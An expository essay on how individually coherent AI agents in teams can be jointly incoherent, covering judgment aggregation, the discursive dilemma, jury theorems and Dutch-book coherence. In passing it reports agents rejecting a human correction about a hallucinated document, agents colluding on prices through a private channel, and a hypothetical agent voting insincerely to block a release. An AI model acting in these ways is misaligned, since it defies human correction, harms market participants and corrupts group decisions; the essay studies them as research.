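# Individual versus collective alignment: whether individually competent AI agents can be jointly incoherent

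## What individual alignment, collective alignment and coherence mean

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, or in keeping with some written set of principles. Most of that effort goes into one system at a time. But companies have begun to run AI systems in teams, and a team can fail because its members' answers do not fit together, even though each member answers its own part of the question sensibly. Checking the members one by one will not catch this failure. How it happens and how to prevent it are partly engineering questions, but logicians, probability theorists and political philosophers long ago took up the same questions about groups of people.

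*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a small example in which three agents work on the same beam and each records its length in a different unit. Design has a 1-metre beam and passes on its length as 1,000 millimetres. Fabrication converts this to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40. Cost correctly converts 40 inches to metres and gets 1.016. Each step looks plausible when checked alone, but no beam matches all the records.

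The agents can be jointly incoherent even if none of them makes a mistake, as Fabrication arguably did. Suppose that every conversion is right, that Cost prices the steel for a 1-metre beam, and that Design then lengthens the beam to 1.2 metres. The price was correct when Cost calculated it, and Design was entitled to change the beam, but anyone who orders from that quote will still buy steel for a 1-metre beam.

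### How a team of agents works

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. To repair a program, an agent might read the code, run it, see where it fails, edit a file and run it again, without a person prompting each step.

A team is several such agents plus the software that connects them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each member by its underlying model, its role (a written instruction that sets out its responsibilities), its tools, the other agents it can reach and, for some members, a first task. Each agent works in its own conversation and cannot see the others' reasoning or chat history, so it learns from them only through messages and files in a shared folder. The paper's basic team has one project manager and eight coders. The manager reads the assignment, divides it into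 eight modules and gives one to each coder. The coders cannot message one another, but their finished modules have to run together as one program.

Every team has some version of that last step, which combines many results into one. When the results are answers rather than code, the team combines them with an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority voting that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment. A judgment here is an agent's answer to a question of fact, of probability or of what ought to be done. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies a very simple rule, practical when computation is scarce, that assigns each question to one specialist and takes that specialist's answer as the group's.

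Other teams have hardly any structure. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as reducing global poverty, using a group chat, email and shared documents. Each agent starts a session with a prompt containing its goal, the recent chat and its own memory file, then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it has to decide what to add to the file. So each agent has only a summary of its own past, and it knows what the other agents did only from what they wrote down.

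### Competence and alignment

Developers mostly train alignment into one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the feedback is based on a written list of principles. Both methods correct a single model's output. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that tests follow the same pattern, with one agent and one user. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) said groups had been neglected because teams of advanced agents were still rare and because single agents already posed many unsolved problems. The first reason is weaker now that such teams are less rare.

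Teams are also awkward to test. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a joint plan can differ depending on which of two agents proposes first, even when both start from identical conditions. Testing a team in one order therefore doesn't show that it works in the other.

Individual competence is an agent's tendency to judge consistently and well when tested alone. It is separate from the agent's aims, so a highly competent agent may pursue the wrong thing. Individual alignment is how well an agent's behaviour, also when tested alone, fits a stated target, such as written principles or the intentions of its principals (the people it acts for).

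A claim of alignment means little without a stated target, because a system can be aligned with one thing and not another. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists five possible targets, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Großmann adds that people have to choose the target before they see the outcome. Otherwise they can call almost any harm "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. This matters even more for groups, because it is easy to mistake a bad joint result for proof that some member was misaligned.

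Collective alignment is how well the behaviour of a group of interacting agents fits a stated target for the group. The target can come from the behaviour of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues asked a team of agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They set a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal, which no program can meet together, and compared the team's compromise with the one the same model made when working alone. The target can also be a written standard. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues judged teams' solutions by the ethical principles in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

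Researchers also use the term in other ways, and the differences can mislead. For Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, collective alignment is the similarity of the agents' preferences, and it is perfect only when those preferences are identical. By that measure the three beam agents, who all want the same beam, have no alignment problem. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, call a group misaligned when interaction moves it away from the opinion it would settle on if it started evenly split. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the word agents favour before they interact with the word groups of them converge on. Neither of the last two measures refers to anything a person wanted from the group, so a finding of "collective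 misalignment" in such a study describes how groups drift and doesn't show that a team has broken its principles.

### Three kinds of coherence

A set of judgments is coherent if someone could hold, or act on, all of them together. The requirements for this depend on the kind of judgment. Agents are jointly incoherent when each agent's own judgments are coherent but their combined judgments are not. A single model can also contradict itself, but that is a separate problem.

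Logical coherence requires that all the verdicts can be true at once. Suppose one agent finds that the billing and reporting systems use the same data format, a second finds that reporting and the archive use the same format, and a third finds that billing and the archive use different formats. Any two of these findings can be true together, but not all three.

Probabilistic coherence requires estimates to obey the laws of probability. In an example from Kotawala, one component of a system puts the chance of a Republican win at 0.6 and another puts the chance of a Democratic win at 0.6. Either number is defensible alone, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The standard test is Bruno de Finetti's theorem, restated in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), that a set of estimates fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can assemble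 bets against it that win whatever happens. In this example, a bettor can sell the system a ticket on each party for 0.6, with each ticket worth 1 if its party wins, so the system pays 1.2 and collects at most 1.

Practical coherence requires that the agents' actions can all succeed and that together they serve the group's purpose. In another of Heng's examples, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Both knew that 10 remained when they decided, so agents can be incoherent in this way without holding false beliefs or disagreeing about the facts. The incoherence can also be in the agents' instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language.

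### Consensus, correctness and cooperation

Consensus is agreement among agents on the same judgment. If consensus is complete, meaning that every agent accepts every judgment in the set, and each agent is coherent, then the group is coherent too, because its judgments are the ones each member already holds. Less than complete consensus does not guarantee coherence, because majorities on several questions can contradict one another even when no single voter does, which is the voting paradox. A team that divides its work seldom has a consensus to rely on, because each agent answers questions that the others never see. This can happen without any disagreement, as it did with the beam agents.

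Coherence also does not require consensus. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system of agents with opposing priorities. A planner pushes for completeness, an executor for practicality and a critic for correctness, and the system releases a result only when every agent with a veto accepts it. The agents disagree about the draft until then, but this does no harm because nobody acts on an unapproved draft.

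The two estimates of 0.6 are also harmless if they sit in separate reports for separate readers. In that case the two components merely differ, and *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing for coherence within one role at a time because it is unclear whether estimates from distinct roles ought to match. The estimates become a problem when a system presents them together and somebody relies on both. Whether a disagreement amounts to incoherence therefore depends partly on how the judgments are later used, which can't be determined by inspecting the agents.

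Coherent judgments can still be false, because coherence only rules out sets of judgments that cannot all be true. Kozobarich describes a group of Village agents that hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it had never existed, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting, and a later history of the Village praised their choice "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The agents' beliefs were consistent with each other: there was a document, they had searched for it, it had vanished, and the humans denied it. The logs even confirmed that they had searched, but there had never been a document.

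Agreement was poor evidence there, and it can also be unstable. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports one run in which most of the eight agents began on one side of a question, but after eight rounds of messages the majority was on the other side. If the question had a right answer, one of those majorities was wrong.

Cooperation concerns how agents work together to pursue their goals. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways it can go wrong: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting where cooperation is unwanted, such as a market. The beam is a case of miscoordination among agents that were willing to cooperate.

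Cooperation can also fail without any incoherence. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion lowers these values to 3 and 0 if both cars pick the same route. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 against 2 if the other car takes the motorway, 6 against 0 if it takes the beach road). So both cars take it and get 3 each, when splitting up would have given them an average of 4. Both journeys still succeed, and the two passengers had no common goal that the cars could have failed to serve.

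When agents collude, their actions fit together, and that is what causes the harm. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play sellers with identical costs, and when they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. By contrast, the company's search for software flaws produced compatible results without requiring cooperation. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum, chose where to look and used about four times as much text found 266. Only 12 flaws appear on both lists. The separate agents never cooperated, and the two searches differed on nearly everything about where to look, yet a programmer could fix all the flaws from both lists without contradiction.

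### What an open-ended setting adds

Someone who knows all the questions beforehand can list which answers have to fit together, and Kotawala's measure of probabilistic incoherence depends on such a list. The measure, called the compositional residual, is the distance from a set of combined estimates to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. For the two estimates of 0.6, the nearest such set is 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.14 away. This distance can be calculated only after someone has declared that the two outcomes exclude each other. Heng's procedure for certifying whether agents see enough to act validly has a similar condition. The certificate covers a stated scope, lapses when the rules change, and cannot cover a variable that nobody thought to model.

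In an open-ended setting, such as the Village, nobody has fixed the questions, tasks and participants in advance. After the Village's agents gained a tool for asking humans to do things in the physical world, one agent proposed a work of art visible from a satellite, and another scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Five minutes later, by Kozobarich's account, the plan had time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors, a relay across 24 time zones and difficulty levels that depended on how many people took part in each region. Each addition made sense given the one before. Each also raised new questions, whose answers had to be consistent with earlier ones. Nobody could have listed these questions at the start, because they were about parts of the plan that did not yet exist.

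Checking every combination of judgments for coherence quickly becomes impractical. Checking pairs is not enough, as the three data formats show. Ten judgments form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and an eleventh judgment raises the number of groups to 2,036. Most of these groups will be harmless, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. Großmann points out that AI systems in wide use can change the preferences and values by which people later judge them, so the target of alignment may change too.

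## Contradictory majority verdicts from consistent agents

Suppose three agents review a piece of software before launch. They must judge whether it is fully tested (p) and whether its data is properly licensed (q), and they agree that the company should release it if and only if both are true. Each agent votes on p, on q, and on whether to release the software, and the majority decides each question.

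| | Tested (p)? | Licensed (q)? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are logically inconsistent, even though each agent's answers are consistent. The group accepts that the software is tested, that the data is licensed, and that these two facts are enough for release, yet it votes against releasing. This happens because one pair of agents accepts that the software is tested and a different pair accepts that the data is licensed. Only Agent 1 accepts both, so only Agent 1 votes for release, and the other two agents outvote it.

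Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it first, in courts where several judges rule on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker case. Three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so a majority of two to one accepts each point, but all three vote against giving up the pay rise.

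Combining numerical estimates can cause the same problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which implies a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also gives figures that don't multiply correctly.

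### The impossibility theorem

There is a strong case for using majority voting to settle a single yes-or-no question. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only procedure for such questions that meets a short list of attractive conditions. *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* discusses May's result alongside List and Pettit's own, which concerns linked questions and rules out many other procedures as well as majority voting.

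List and Pettit place three conditions on the aggregation rule. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of votes that coherent agents could cast. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if the agents swap ballots, so that no agent's vote counts for more than another's. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on each proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

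The group's verdicts must also be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem is that no rule can meet all of these conditions once two or more agents vote on p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q".

The table contains most of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, and a given number has the same effect for every proposition. Here p, q and "do not release" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "do not release", so completeness requires it to accept release. But release implies p, which it has not accepted. The same argument works for larger odd groups,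 because the three counts stay equal when agents are added in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything. If a fourth agent who answers yes to everything joins the original three, release has two votes for and two against, so a rule that depends only on the number of supporters must accept both release and its negation, or neither.

Giving some agents more weight than others leaves few ways to avoid contradictory verdicts. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) dropped anonymity, the condition that all agents count equally, and found that only two kinds of rule were left that met the other conditions. Under dictatorship, the group always adopts one particular agent's answers, and under inverse dictatorship, it always adopts the opposite of each of that agent's answers. Inverse dictatorship fails for the software because reversing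 Agent 2's answers would mean releasing it untested, so only dictatorship remains.

Systematicity is a strong demand. A weaker condition, independence, still requires the verdict on each proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition, but it allows different propositions to have different voting thresholds. Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, and Dietrich and List showed that even independence leaves only dictatorship when the propositions are linked densely enough. Dietrich and List also assume that the group accepts whatever every member accepts. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings follows as a special case.

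The software questions are linked more loosely, and a veto rule still works for them. Under this rule the group affirms p, q or release only if every agent affirms it. The group therefore affirms release exactly when everyone affirms both p and q, so it cannot contradict itself. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, worked out when such rules exist. A small change in the link can rule them out. Suppose p is "the server uses the new data format", q is "the client uses the new data format", and the two are compatible if and only if p and q have the same answer. One agent thinks that only the server has changed, and another thinks that only the client has. Under the veto rule the group concludes that neither has changed, which implies that they are compatible, but it also judges them incompatible because both agents do. Nehring and Puppe proved that for links of this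 kind, dictatorship is the only independent rule that stays consistent, provided that extra support never counts against a proposition.

### Ways out and their costs

A group that wants coherent verdicts has to give up one of the conditions. The same three ballots then lead to quite different results:

| Procedure | Tested? | Licensed? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on p and q only | yes | yes | yes |
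| Majority vote on release only | no verdict | no verdict | no |
| Fixed order: tested, release, licensed | yes | no | no |
| More than two-thirds on each question | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Veto for every agent | no | no | no |
| Nearest coherent set of answers | tie | tie | tie |

Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give opposite decisions. In a premise vote, the group votes on the tests and the licence and deduces the rest, so its answers are always consistent. But it may overrule a majority on the decision itself, or even everybody, as with the pay rise. The group also has to agree on what counts as a premise. That is easy in the software example, but in an economy, where every variable affects the others, there may be no natural starting point.

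Premise voting is also open to manipulation. Agent 2 opposes release because of the licence. If it also votes insincerely against the tests, p fails by two votes to one and the release is blocked. Dietrich and List proved in 2026 that a rule that gives no agent such an opportunity must decide each question only by the votes on that question. A group usually has to drop this condition to be coherent. The result concerns opportunities for manipulation, which an agent that only wants to report what it found may never use. The danger is greater in teams whose designers deliberately give the agents opposing priorities.

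A vote on release alone avoids this problem but leaves the group without reasons. The developers learn that they may not release the software but can't tell what to fix, because most members found nothing wrong with the tests and most found nothing wrong with the licence. The US Supreme Court faces a similar difficulty. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, whenever scholars have found a discursive dilemma in one of the Court's cases, the outcome most justices preferred has stood. But such decisions make confusing precedents, because later courts need the reasons as well as the result.

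Another option is to take the questions in a fixed order and skip the vote on any question that earlier answers have already settled, but whoever sets the order may then be choosing the outcome. If the group votes first on whether the software is tested and then on whether the data is licensed, it approves both and must release the software. If it votes on testing and then on release, it rejects release and must conclude that the data is unlicensed, even though two of the three agents think it is licensed.

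Supermajority voting meets all three of List and Pettit's conditions on the rule but gives up completeness, so the group often reaches no verdict. With k propositions, the group accepts a verdict only if more than (k − 1)/k of the agents support it. Fewer than 1/k of the agents then reject each accepted verdict. There are at most k accepted verdicts, so the agents who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group. At least one agent therefore accepts them all, and because that agent's verdicts are coherent, the group's are too. For three propositions the threshold is more than two-thirds, which in a group of three means unanimity, and for ten it is more than 90%.

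Some AI systems already use thresholds, though for other reasons. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) allows "no consensus" as an output when too few copies of a model agree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes a supermajority rule set at 66%. Two out of three agents meet that threshold, so if the three reviewers applied the rule to each question, their collective verdicts would still contradict each other, as they do under simple majority.

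The veto rule lowers accuracy when one agent's mistake can block a correct verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) compared ways of combining the verdicts of three model judges that had to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or conflicts. When a single vote of "conflicting" was enough to stop the panel from taking a side, the panel caught 89% of the truly conflicting cases, up from 77% under majority voting, but its accuracy on the clear-cut cases fell from 78% to 67%.

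Distance-based rules pick the coherent set of answers that differs least from the agents' ballots. If each difference from an agent's answer counts as one point, yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no each score 4, and no-no-no scores 5. The three tied sets are the agents' own ballots, so any tie-breaker makes the group adopt all of one agent's answers. Agent 2 can also break the tie against release by casting the same insincere vote on the tests.

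The last option is to keep majority voting and hope that the agents' disagreements are orderly. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that an odd-sized group avoids the dilemma if its members can be arranged in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority is as coherent as that member. The three reviewers cannot be arranged this way. Agent 1 would have to be in the middle to separate the votes on p and on q, but Agent 1 is the only one who supports release, so there would be an opponent of release on each side.

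Nobody can order agents to disagree in this way, but discussion sometimes helps people do so. It is doubtful that discussion would do the same for language models. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found that groups of models began with about a third of the diversity of perspective seen in human citizens' assemblies, and that discussion pushed the models' views further apart, whereas it had drawn the humans' views together. This is only indirect evidence, because a group's views can be far apart and still lie along a single line.

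### Which procedure finds the truth?

A coherent group can still be wrong, so which procedure is most often right is a separate question. The usual starting point is the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. With three agents who are each right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five such agents, that probability is 0.837.

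In the software example, assume that each agent has a 0.7 chance of being right about the tests and, independently, about the licence. If both are in order, premise voting leads to release with probability 0.784², or about 0.61. Voting directly on release does worse, at 0.49, because an agent usually has to be right about both to vote for it. If only one is in order, voting directly on release does better, wrongly releasing the software 11% of the time, compared with 17% for premise voting. A small team that fears a bad launch much more than a delay may therefore prefer to vote directly on release.

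As the group grows, its majorities on p and q become almost certainly right. But when both are true, each agent votes for release with probability only 0.49, so a large enough group will almost certainly affirm both premises and deny the conclusion. Adding more agents makes this contradiction more likely. Dietrich and List prove that contradictions disappear as groups grow, but their theorem assumes that members are more likely right than wrong on every question, including the conclusion. To meet that assumption here, each agent would need at least a 0.71 chance of being right on each premise.

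If p and q were each as likely true as false beforehand, the two-to-one votes in the table make each of them 70% likely. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. So premise voting leads to release when release is slightly more likely than not to be a mistake, even though each majority is probably right. A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* objects more generally that premise voting rounds each majority to true or false and then derives the conclusion from the rounded values. Another commenter would rather pool the evidence than the votes. This works well when the evidence can be shared. If Agent 2 has found an expired licence, for example, the others can read it, and there's no need to vote. Pooling works less well when the agents interpret the same evidence differently, and keeping probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts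 introduces other kinds of incoherence.

All of these figures depend on independent errors. If the three agents always give the same answer, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single agent. If they share one answer half the time and otherwise judge independently, the probability is 0.742. The majority can even do worse than a single agent. If each pair of agents errs together with probability 0.15 and no agent ever errs alone, each agent is still right with probability 0.7, but the majority is right with probability only 0.55.

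Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual majority was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes, and at that correlation no number of extra judges would raise this above 2.6. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the independent one.

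Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o, and the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with people. Questions of law are less open to that doubt. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *STRIVE* (2026), which used a much smaller set of 30 items, a jury of weaker judges also scored less than its best member, 33% compared with 47%.

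Dietrich and List showed that larger groups become more accurate despite common causes if the shared evidence helps more often than it misleads. Their accuracy levels off below 1, however, because the evidence will sometimes mislead everyone. Discussion can also help where voting doesn't. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better judgments after discussion than simple aggregation of their answers produced, in tasks that included forecasting and spotting hidden malicious behaviour. The benefit depended on the models coming from different families.

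### How far the result applies to AI agents

Shared errors have one advantage: agents that always give the same answers cannot produce the dilemma. Three independent agents with the 0.7 chances used above would reach contradictory majority verdicts in 13% of cases where both premises are true. A team made of copies of one model will probably produce the dilemma less often than a mixed team because the copies tend to make the same errors, which is also why the team gains less from voting.

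Copies of a model differ a little because its answers vary from run to run. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats such copies as independent voters and proves that, with enough of them, even a slight lead for the right answer makes it almost certain to win. The same result holds for a wrong answer that the model slightly favours. Different models, or copies with different tools and documents, disagree more often. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged a long series of assertions. Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 11% of them, and Claude and Gemini on 22%. That is enough disagreement for a dilemma to arise if the questions are linked.

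Many teams make decisions without voting. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems rely on majority voting, a judge or consensus. A judge that answers every question itself is a dictator in the theorem's sense, so the group is as coherent as the judge but may waste what the other agents know. Complete consensus on every question also keeps the group coherent, as long as it holds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives a case in which two of three agents first answer 17 and a majority later answers 13. If a team records its verdict on the tests in one round and its verdict on release in another, the two can contradict each other even if every agent was coherent in each round.

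Assigning each question to a specialist does not prevent contradictions either. If Agent 2 rules on the tests, Agent 3 on the licence and Agent 2 on release, the answers are yes, yes and no, the same contradiction as under majority voting. The theorems cover this case because they apply to any fixed way of turning the agents' answers into group answers, and a rule is a dictatorship only if the same agent decides every question.

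There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The experiments with model panels score each question separately, so they measure whether the majority is right, not whether its answers are consistent. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, comes closer to premise voting. Three model judges rule on small points, such as whether a consultant asked about a particular fact, and the benchmark builds its scores from those rulings. It uses the median of the three judges' scores. Using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on two of its measures, so the choice of rule matters, but this does not show whether the panel ever contradicted itself. A better test would give mixed teams sets of linked questions, count the contradictions, and record how often each way of resolving them led to the right decision.

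In an open-ended setting, the questions also arrive one at a time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. A team of agents could likewise approve the tests one month and the licence the next, before anyone asks about release. If the majority view on release contradicts those verdicts, the team has to overrule that majority or revise an earlier verdict that other people may already have relied on.

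Most of the remedies are harder to use here. Premise voting requires knowing which questions will turn out to be premises, and a distance-based rule requires a list of the links between questions. The supermajority needed to guarantee consistent verdicts depends on the number of questions, which keeps growing. A 70% threshold is enough for three questions but too low for four, and the required threshold approaches unanimity as questions accumulate.

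## Probability estimates that cannot all hold together

Agents' answers can conflict even when the agents give probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. Suppose the two earlier estimates of 0.6, one for a Republican win and one for a Democratic win, come from two agents that each studied one party's campaign, and that no other party can win.

Anyone who trusts both numbers and buys a ticket on each party at those prices loses 0.2 whoever wins. If both agents had said 0.4, a bettor could buy both tickets from them for 0.8 and collect 1. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if it guarantees that one side loses.

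### De Finetti's argument

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called estimates coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves half of de Finetti's theorem with a recipe for exploiting each law of probability that an agent might break. One law is that if two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent gives two such events probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, but gives "one or the other" only 0.6. A bettor sells the agent a ticket on each event, for 0.7 in total, and buys from it a ticket on "one or the other" for 0.6. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.1. If the agent's estimate for "one or the other" is too high, the bettor reverses every bet.

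In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose estimates obey the laws of probability. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any combination does too, whereas a combination that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain.

It is less clear why an agent should care. It can refuse to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who took the other side of every bet would guarantee it a gain. Incoherence can even be reasonable. A person who can't tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may sensibly give it a probability of 0.5, although coherence requires 1 if it is. The election agents are in a similar position if neither knows that there are only two candidates. But incoherent estimates can cause waste even when nobody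 bets. A printer that relies on both agents' estimates, and prints victory posters whenever a win is more likely than not, will print posters for both parties and throw one batch away.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does not share the doubt in *Revealed Rationality* about comparing estimates across roles. It argues that separate prompts yield separate estimates of the same world, so an agent that gives a probability for rain in one conversation should not give a higher one for rain and cold in another. That seems right for one agent questioned twice. But if two agents have different evidence, one can be justified in giving rain a probability of 0.6 and the other in giving no rain 0.6, so whoever combines their estimates has to reconcile them.

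### Incoherence as a distance

Kotawala treats a set of estimates as a point in space and defines the compositional residual as the distance from that point to the nearest coherent set of estimates. The election estimates are the point (0.6, 0.6), and the coherent pairs form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5), so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

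The same construction works for any number of yes-or-no questions. Each combination of answers that the links between the questions permit becomes a point, with yes written as 1 and no as 0. The coherent set consists of those points and all their weighted averages, because a probability distribution is a set of weights on the possible combinations. For three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the coherent set is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Links with "and" are less restrictive. If p and q each have probability 0.7, "p and q" can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

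A bettor can also use the nearest coherent point to decide how to trade. Suppose a system gives p 0.6, q 0.8 and "p and q" 0.7. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.65, 0.8 and 0.65. The bettor buys a ticket wherever the system's estimate is too low and sells one wherever it is too high. Here it buys p for 0.6 and sells "p and q" for 0.7. The system has paid 0.1 more than it received, and it cannot recover this loss because whenever its "p and q" ticket wins, it also owes the bettor for p. If the bettor trades at most one ticket per question, the guaranteed loss on m questions is at most √m times the residual. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger with showing in 2015 that distance-based and Dutch-book measures of incoherence coincide.

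### When coherent agents make a coherent group

Suppose that each question belongs to one agent, that the system adopts that agent's answer, and that each agent's own answers are coherent. Kotawala proves that the combined estimates are then certain to be coherent if and only if no constraint links questions that belong to different agents. A constraint rules out some combination of answers, as when one event excludes another or guarantees it. Correlation alone is not a constraint. Rain in Paris makes rain in Lyon more likely, but any pair of probabilities for the two is coherent.

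In one direction, the proof starts from the fact that without links between agents, any coherent answers from one agent are compatible with any coherent answers from another. The squared distance to the joint coherent set is therefore a sum with one term for each agent. Each term is zero because each agent is coherent, so the total is zero. Alternatively, treating the agents' questions as independent and multiplying their probability distributions gives a single distribution that fits every estimate.

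Conversely, if there is a link, it rules out some set of estimates that breaks none of the agents' own constraints. If each agent answers with its share of that set, every agent is coherent, but their combined answers are the estimates that the link rules out. The two 0.6s are an example, since 0.6 is a coherent answer to a single question.

Tests of individual agents cannot catch this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books against an agent that gives one event two probabilities under two descriptions, rates a narrow event as more likely than a broader one that contains it, or gives an event and its complement probabilities that don't sum to 1. Each test compares two probabilities from the same agent, so an agent that has answered only one question about one party passes them all.

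A team can avoid the problem by having every agent answer every question and averaging the results. If one agent gives the Republican 0.6 and the Democrat 0.4, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 for each. Any average of coherent estimates is coherent, because the set of coherent estimates contains every weighted average of its members. The averaged GDP figures in the previous section failed because GDP is a product, and averaging preserves sums but not products. Because it doesn't preserve products, averaging can also lose a judgment that all the agents share. Suppose two agents each consider p and q independent. One gives each event 0.9 and therefore gives "p and q" 0.81, while the other gives each event 0.1 and "p and q" 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for "p and q", which are coherent, but if the events were independent, the probability of "p and q"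 would be 0.25.

The main drawback is the extra work. Ten agents would each have to produce an estimate for every question, including questions outside their specialisms, and a team usually divides its work to avoid this.

### How often it happens

The theorem shows that coherent agents can be jointly incoherent, but not how often they are or by how much. In Kotawala's worst case, four language models each saw only one of four sectors (infrastructure, model labs, applications and "other") and estimated the probability that it would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. The estimates were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 instead of 1. The nearest coherent set lowers each estimate by 0.375, to 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. The residual is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75, or 0.749 before rounding.

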